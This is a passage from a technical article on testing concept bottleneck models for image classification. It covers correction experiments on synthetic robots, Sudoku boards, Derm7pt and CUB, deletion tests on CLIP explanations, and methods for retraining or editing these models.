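Here $g$ predicts the concepts, $t$ applies the corrections, $h$ is the final layer, and each term is the share of images classified correctly. A positive gain means a person correcting the concepts does better than the network alone. The ordinary network gets 88 percent of the robots right.

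They correct a robot's concepts only if the answers have more than a 20 percent chance of changing its label. For example, if the model gives pointy feet a 70 percent probability, and flat feet would change the prediction, the chance is 30 percent. Robots at or below the threshold keep their original predictions. For the rest, they correct at most one concept, at most three, or all of them.

They compare five sets of concepts. The first contains seven of the parts in the labelling rule. The second is what annotators might list from a limited sample. It replaces pointy or flat feet with six specific foot shapes, the only ones of the test's ten that appear in the training pictures. The third has the same 12 concepts as the second, but CLIP labels them. A language model wrote the fourth, and CLIP chose the fifth from single words. The model is an ordinary CBM for the first two sets and LF-CBM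 for the others.

| Concepts | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All | Gain with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts in the rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% | about +4 |
| Listed from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% | about −2 |
| Same list, CLIP labels | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% | about −34 |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% | about −24 |
| Words chosen by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% | about −20 |

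The corrections in the table always match the dataset's labels. They help the two models with accurate labels and harm all three automated ones. With CLIP's labels, correcting every concept brings the model's accuracy close to chance.

### What went wrong in the robots experiments

The model doesn't beat the ordinary network on the second set because the set lacks a concept. Forty percent of the test robots have a foot shape that is not on the list, so all six foot concepts are correctly marked absent and no concept records whether the foot is pointy. With every concept corrected, the model classifies 77 percent of these robots correctly, compared with 92 percent of the others. Three designs that pass extra image information along with the concepts didn't beat the ordinary network on this set either.

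For the automated sets, Skirzyński and colleagues blame leakage, which they test with a control. They repeat the corrections on the same robots and concepts, but insert the model's own yes/no answers instead of the true ones. No concept switches between present and absent, so the only change is that a yes or no replaces the detailed score. The table gives the change in accuracy on the corrected robots, averaged over the three budgets.

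| Concepts | Model's own answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Listed from a sample | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Same list, CLIP labels | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Words chosen by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With CLIP's labels, overwriting the scores causes most of the damage, whatever the answers are. This is good evidence that the final layer was using something in the scores beyond whether the concepts are present.

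The last two rows are harder to interpret because their two columns are identical, which would happen if the reference labels agreed with the model's own answers almost everywhere. These reference labels may well come from a model too, since the program that draws the robots doesn't record whether a phrase written by a language model applies. The row with CLIP's labels is firmer evidence because the true body parts are known.

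The control also can't separate leakage from a poor choice of replacement value, since LF-CBM enters the corrected answers as 5th and 95th percentile scores. To separate them, the tester can turn all the concept scores into yes/no values, train a new final layer on those, and measure its accuracy without any corrections. If accuracy recovers, the old layer was just not fitted to the new values. If it stays low, the lost information was in the exact scores.

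A flat curve can also result from correcting too few images. The concept embedding model, one of the elaborate designs, represents each concept by a vector. It barely lost accuracy on the automated sets, but the selection rule had picked only about 5 percent of its robot images for correction, so its accuracy could hardly change. Evaluators should report the share of images corrected alongside every curve.

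### When the person answering makes mistakes

Skirzyński and colleagues also replaced the perfect answers with answers from either a simulated expert, who is right 80 percent of the time on every concept, or a language model that looks at the picture. The language model was also right about 80 percent of the time on the first two concept sets, but it recovered only 11 percent of the improvement from perfect answers, while the expert recovered 42 percent.

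The language model's mistakes were concentrated on knees, where it did no better than guessing. The concept layer couldn't detect knees either, so knees needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the results swapped too. To judge how useful a source of corrections is, the tester therefore needs the source's accuracy on the concepts the model gets wrong, because average accuracy is a poor guide.

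### Real photos

Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the correction test on Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion photos with seven concepts from clinicians, and on 25 CUB species with the original photo-by-photo labels.

| Dataset and model | No corrections | One | A few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, human labels | 69.0% | 72.5% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, label-free | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.2% | 68.8% |
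| CUB, human labels | 39.6% | 43.6% | 42.5% | 70.6% |
| CUB, label-free | 84.8% | 83.6% | 83.3% | 44.5% |

"A few" corrections means up to five concepts on Derm7pt and up to ten on CUB. The label-free model starts level or ahead on both datasets but never improves when given the true concept values. On Derm7pt it does worst with a few corrections, so reporting only the two ends of the curve would hide a drop of more than nine points.

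The collapse on CUB comes from one training run, and rare attributes may account for part of it through the percentile rule. The CUB labels are also noisy, which would explain why the human-labelled model reaches only 70.6 percent with all 312 attributes corrected. Noise is unlikely to explain the label-free model's 40-point loss, though, because the human-labelled model gained 31 points from the same labels.

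### Sudoku and the cost of corrections

In the second benchmark, a model checks completed Sudoku boards. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. The benchmark is meant to measure how much work corrections take. It doesn't test label-free concepts, because its labels are exact.

The model decides a board only when it is confident enough to be right 99 percent of the time, and otherwise asks a person to check some of the concepts. The measure is

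$$\mathrm{WorkSaved}=\text{share of boards decided}-\text{average share of concepts a person checks}$$

The ordinary CBM decides 79.8 percent of clearly drawn boards with no help, while a network without concepts decides 2.6 percent. If a person may check up to three concepts per deferred board, the work saved rises to 81.9 percent. With no limit on checks, the model decides 88.5 percent of boards, but subtracting 14 points for the checking leaves 74.5 percent of the work saved. These differences in work saved are within the spread between runs, so one can safely conclude only that unlimited checking has no clear benefit.

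Small concept errors matter more on the boards than on the robots. Blurring the boards lowered concept accuracy from 97.5 to 92.3 percent, but raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25 to 59 percent. The work saved without any checking fell to 58.8 percent.

Checking the concepts by hand would take a long time in a model that uses dozens of them per decision. Before recommending corrections as a feature, a tester should estimate this time by multiplying the number of concepts per decision by the time it takes to check each one.

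### Deleting the top concepts

Unlike correction tests, deletion tests don't require true answers, only the model. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a deletion test to support a method called EZPC. CLIP classifies a photo by comparing its image vector with the text vector of each class name, so it can do this without training on the classes. EZPC learns a matrix that turns both vectors into scores on the same list of concepts. The contribution $s_j$ of concept $j$ is the photo's score on that concept times the class name's score on it, and the class score $f$ is the sum of all the contributions.

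The test removes the $n$ largest contributions from the class score and measures the drop. Written out, the drop is

$$\Delta_n=\mathbb{E}\big[f-f'\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[f-\Big(f-\sum_{j\in\text{top }n}s_j\Big)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\in\text{top }n}s_j\Big]$$

The drop is the sum of the contributions listed in the explanation. It rises with $n$ as long as the next contribution is positive, and the top ten concepts must produce a larger drop than ten random ones because their contributions are the ten largest. Ozdemir and colleagues present these drops as evidence that the concepts cause the prediction, but a linear model would produce the same drops if its concept names were shuffled.

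They also report how often the predicted class changed, on 5,000 ImageNet-100 photos, and that is a more informative result.

| Concepts removed | Average drop in class score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| Top 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| Top 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |
| 10 at random | near 0 | 1.4% |

The top ten concepts clearly matter more than ten random ones. But in 83 percent of the photos, removing every concept in a ten-concept explanation does not change the prediction.

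The drops suggest that this is because contributions are spread over many concepts. The first concept contributes 0.031 on average and the sixth to tenth still contribute about 0.020 each, so the list has no natural cutoff. Ozdemir and colleagues also count about 490 concepts per image with a contribution above 0.01. These add up to at least 4.9 on average, compared with 0.226 for the top ten, so the top ten hold less than 5 percent of the supporting total. They conclude that explanations can be faithful without being sparse, but their figures fit better with a dense model whose decisions rest mostly on concepts outside the explanation.

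### Making a deletion test informative

Deleting ten random concepts is a weak baseline for deleting the top ten. Only about a tenth of EZPC's 4,751 concepts have a contribution above 0.01, so ten random picks include about one of these. Deleting the concepts ranked 11th to 20th would be a stricter baseline. If that changes nearly as many predictions as deleting the top ten, the explanation's cut-off is arbitrary.

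The tester also has to delete the concepts from every class's score. Subtracting their contributions only from the predicted class changes the prediction whenever the sum of those contributions exceeds that class's lead over the runner-up. But "feathers" also supports a rival bird, so removing it from both scores may leave the lead unchanged. For models with raw scores, the tester should also replace a deleted concept score with its average instead of zero, as in the top-five pruning test.

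Changed predictions don't show whether the concept names are meaningful, so the tester can run the same deletions on a random-word version of the model with the same number of concepts and the same sparsity. That model will also change its prediction when it loses its largest contributions. If the two models' predictions change at similar rates, the deletion test has measured how the final layer spreads its weights, not what the concepts mean.

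### Retraining after removal

Deleting a concept from one photo shows whether the final layer uses it, but not whether other concepts carry the same information. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes two ways simple removal fails. The remaining concepts may partly encode the removed one, so its influence persists. Or the model may have relied on the removed concept so heavily that it no longer works well.

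A tester can check whether a concept supplies information that the others lack by removing it from the whole model, recording the accuracy, and then training a new final layer on the remaining concepts. If accuracy drops and then recovers after retraining, the other concepts contain the same information, and if it stays low, they don't. As a control, the tester can do the same with a random concept that has a similar total weight.

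Enouen and Galhotra want to stop a model from using an undesired concept, such as a beach background for a waterbird, so a recovery in accuracy isn't enough for them. The retrained model might have found the beach through another concept. Their method, CBDebug, has three steps after a person marks the undesired concepts:

1. Score every training photo on the marked concepts.
2. Give each photo a weight that breaks the link between those scores and the class.
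3. Alter photos that follow the unwanted pattern, for example by mixing an image of bamboo into a waterbird's watery background, and retrain both the concept layer and the final layer.

The second step is to train a classifier to tell the real pairs of scores and classes from pairs with the classes shuffled. If it gives a photo the probability $\eta$ of coming from the shuffled set, the photo's weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. Suppose 450 of 500 waterbirds are on beaches and the other 50 are on grass, while 450 of 500 landbirds are on grass and the other 50 are on beaches. Shuffling would put about 250 waterbirds on each background. Waterbirds on beaches then get a weight of $250/450 = 0.56$ and waterbirds on grass a weight of $250/50 = 5$. With landbirds weighted the same way, the background no longer predicts the class.

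The method was tested on a post-hoc CBM and on a model that uses image patches as concepts, using datasets with known misleading patterns. It improved accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as waterbirds on land, by up to 26 percent over the original model.

CBDebug uses the marked scores as labels, so it depends on each score measuring the concept it is named after. If the "beach" score actually tracks the colour blue, the method will break the link between blue and waterbirds but may leave the link between beaches and waterbirds intact. Testing on photos with the usual backgrounds swapped avoids this reliance on the scores.

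### Editing the final layer's weights

A person can also correct the model's rule instead of its scores. Oikarinen and colleagues divide the errors of their ImageNet LF-CBM into four types: a wrong or ambiguous label, a missing concept, a wrong concept score and a wrong final-layer weight. A wrong score has to be corrected for the individual photo. For example, the model classified a kitchen strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, because the concept "a hat" scored 2.70, and setting that score to zero fixed the prediction.

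For a wrong weight, they pick a concept that scores high on the photo and belongs to the true class more than to the predicted one. They then raise its weight for the true class and lower it for the predicted class by the same amount:

$$\Delta w=\frac{\Delta a+b}{2\,g_i(z)}$$

$\Delta a$ is the predicted class's lead over the true class, $g_i(z)$ is the concept's score, and $b$ is the lead the true class should have after the intervention. If the wrong class leads by 0.8, the concept scores 3.0 and $b$ is 0.4, then the weight change $\Delta w$ is 0.2. The true class gains 0.6 and the wrong class loses 0.6, so the true class goes from 0.8 behind to 0.4 ahead.

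The model misclassified a photo of a hamper as a shopping basket. Hampers are more often woven, so the weights for the concept "made of rope or string" were edited. Five such edits changed 10 of the final layer's 4.5 million weights, corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and introduced 17 new errors. Accuracy rose from 71.98 to 72.02 percent overall, and by 4.2 points on the ten classes involved.

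A gap of 38 to 17 is larger than chance would usually produce. But the five edits were the beneficial ones that Oikarinen and colleagues found in a quick exploration, and they measured the benefit on the same validation images. A fair count would use new images and include every edit they tried.

Even then, a successful edit is weak evidence that the concept fits its name, because editing any score that is higher for hampers than for shopping baskets would fix some hamper predictions. To test the name, the tester can make an edit with the same $b$ on a concept with an unrelated name, such as "a fishing net", that scores about as high on the photo, and compare how many other predictions the two edits fix. If they fix equally many, the person's knowledge of woven hampers added nothing.

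An edit can also reduce how much a model gains from corrections. In the robots benchmark, Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight for knees to be zero or higher, which might seem sensible because knees appear on both types of robot. The true weight is negative, so the rule forced it to zero. Accuracy before corrections rose because the concept layer's predictions about knees were no better than guesses. But correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original model. It is therefore worth plotting the correction curve again after an edit.

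### Editing the image

The most direct test of a concept is to change the feature in the photo and check whether the concept's score changes to match. If the tester paints a goldfinch's belly white, the "yellow belly" score should fall, and the "short bill" score should stay about the same. This suits label-free models because the tester doesn't have to choose a replacement score and knows from the edit whether the feature is present.

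The linear final layer lets the tester trace the effect on the class. If the edit changes each concept score by $\Delta g_i$, the score of class $j$ changes by

$$\Delta S_j=\sum_{i=1}^{k}(W_F)_{ji}\,\Delta g_i$$

Suppose an edit to the belly lowers the goldfinch score by 3.0 and the "yellow belly" score by 1.0, and that concept has a weight of 2.2. "Yellow belly" then accounts for 2.2 of the fall, and the other 0.8 comes through concepts that should have nothing to do with the belly. If the class score falls but the "yellow belly" score doesn't change, the model is using the belly through other concepts.

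Editing a photo may itself disturb the network's scores, so the test needs two controls. Repainting the belly in its original yellow with the same tool measures this effect. Recolouring a background patch of the same size shows whether the score responds to any change in colour. A program like the robot generator avoids both problems because it can redraw the same robot with different feet, but Skirzyński and colleagues' experiments change concept values rather than pictures.

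Koh and colleagues edited backgrounds on a large scale by cutting the birds out of the CUB photos and pasting each species onto one type of scene, such as a forest path, for training. They then reassigned the scenes for testing. An ordinary network misclassified 63 percent of the test birds and a CBM misclassified 48 percent, so the concepts gave some protection against the change in background.

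The CBM's concept error was 6.9 percent on birds pasted onto new backgrounds, compared with 3.1 percent on the original photos. A bird's attributes don't change with its background, so some of the concept scores were probably responding to the background. Part of the rise could also come from pasted birds being harder to recognise. Testing pasted birds on the backgrounds used in training would show whether this is the case.
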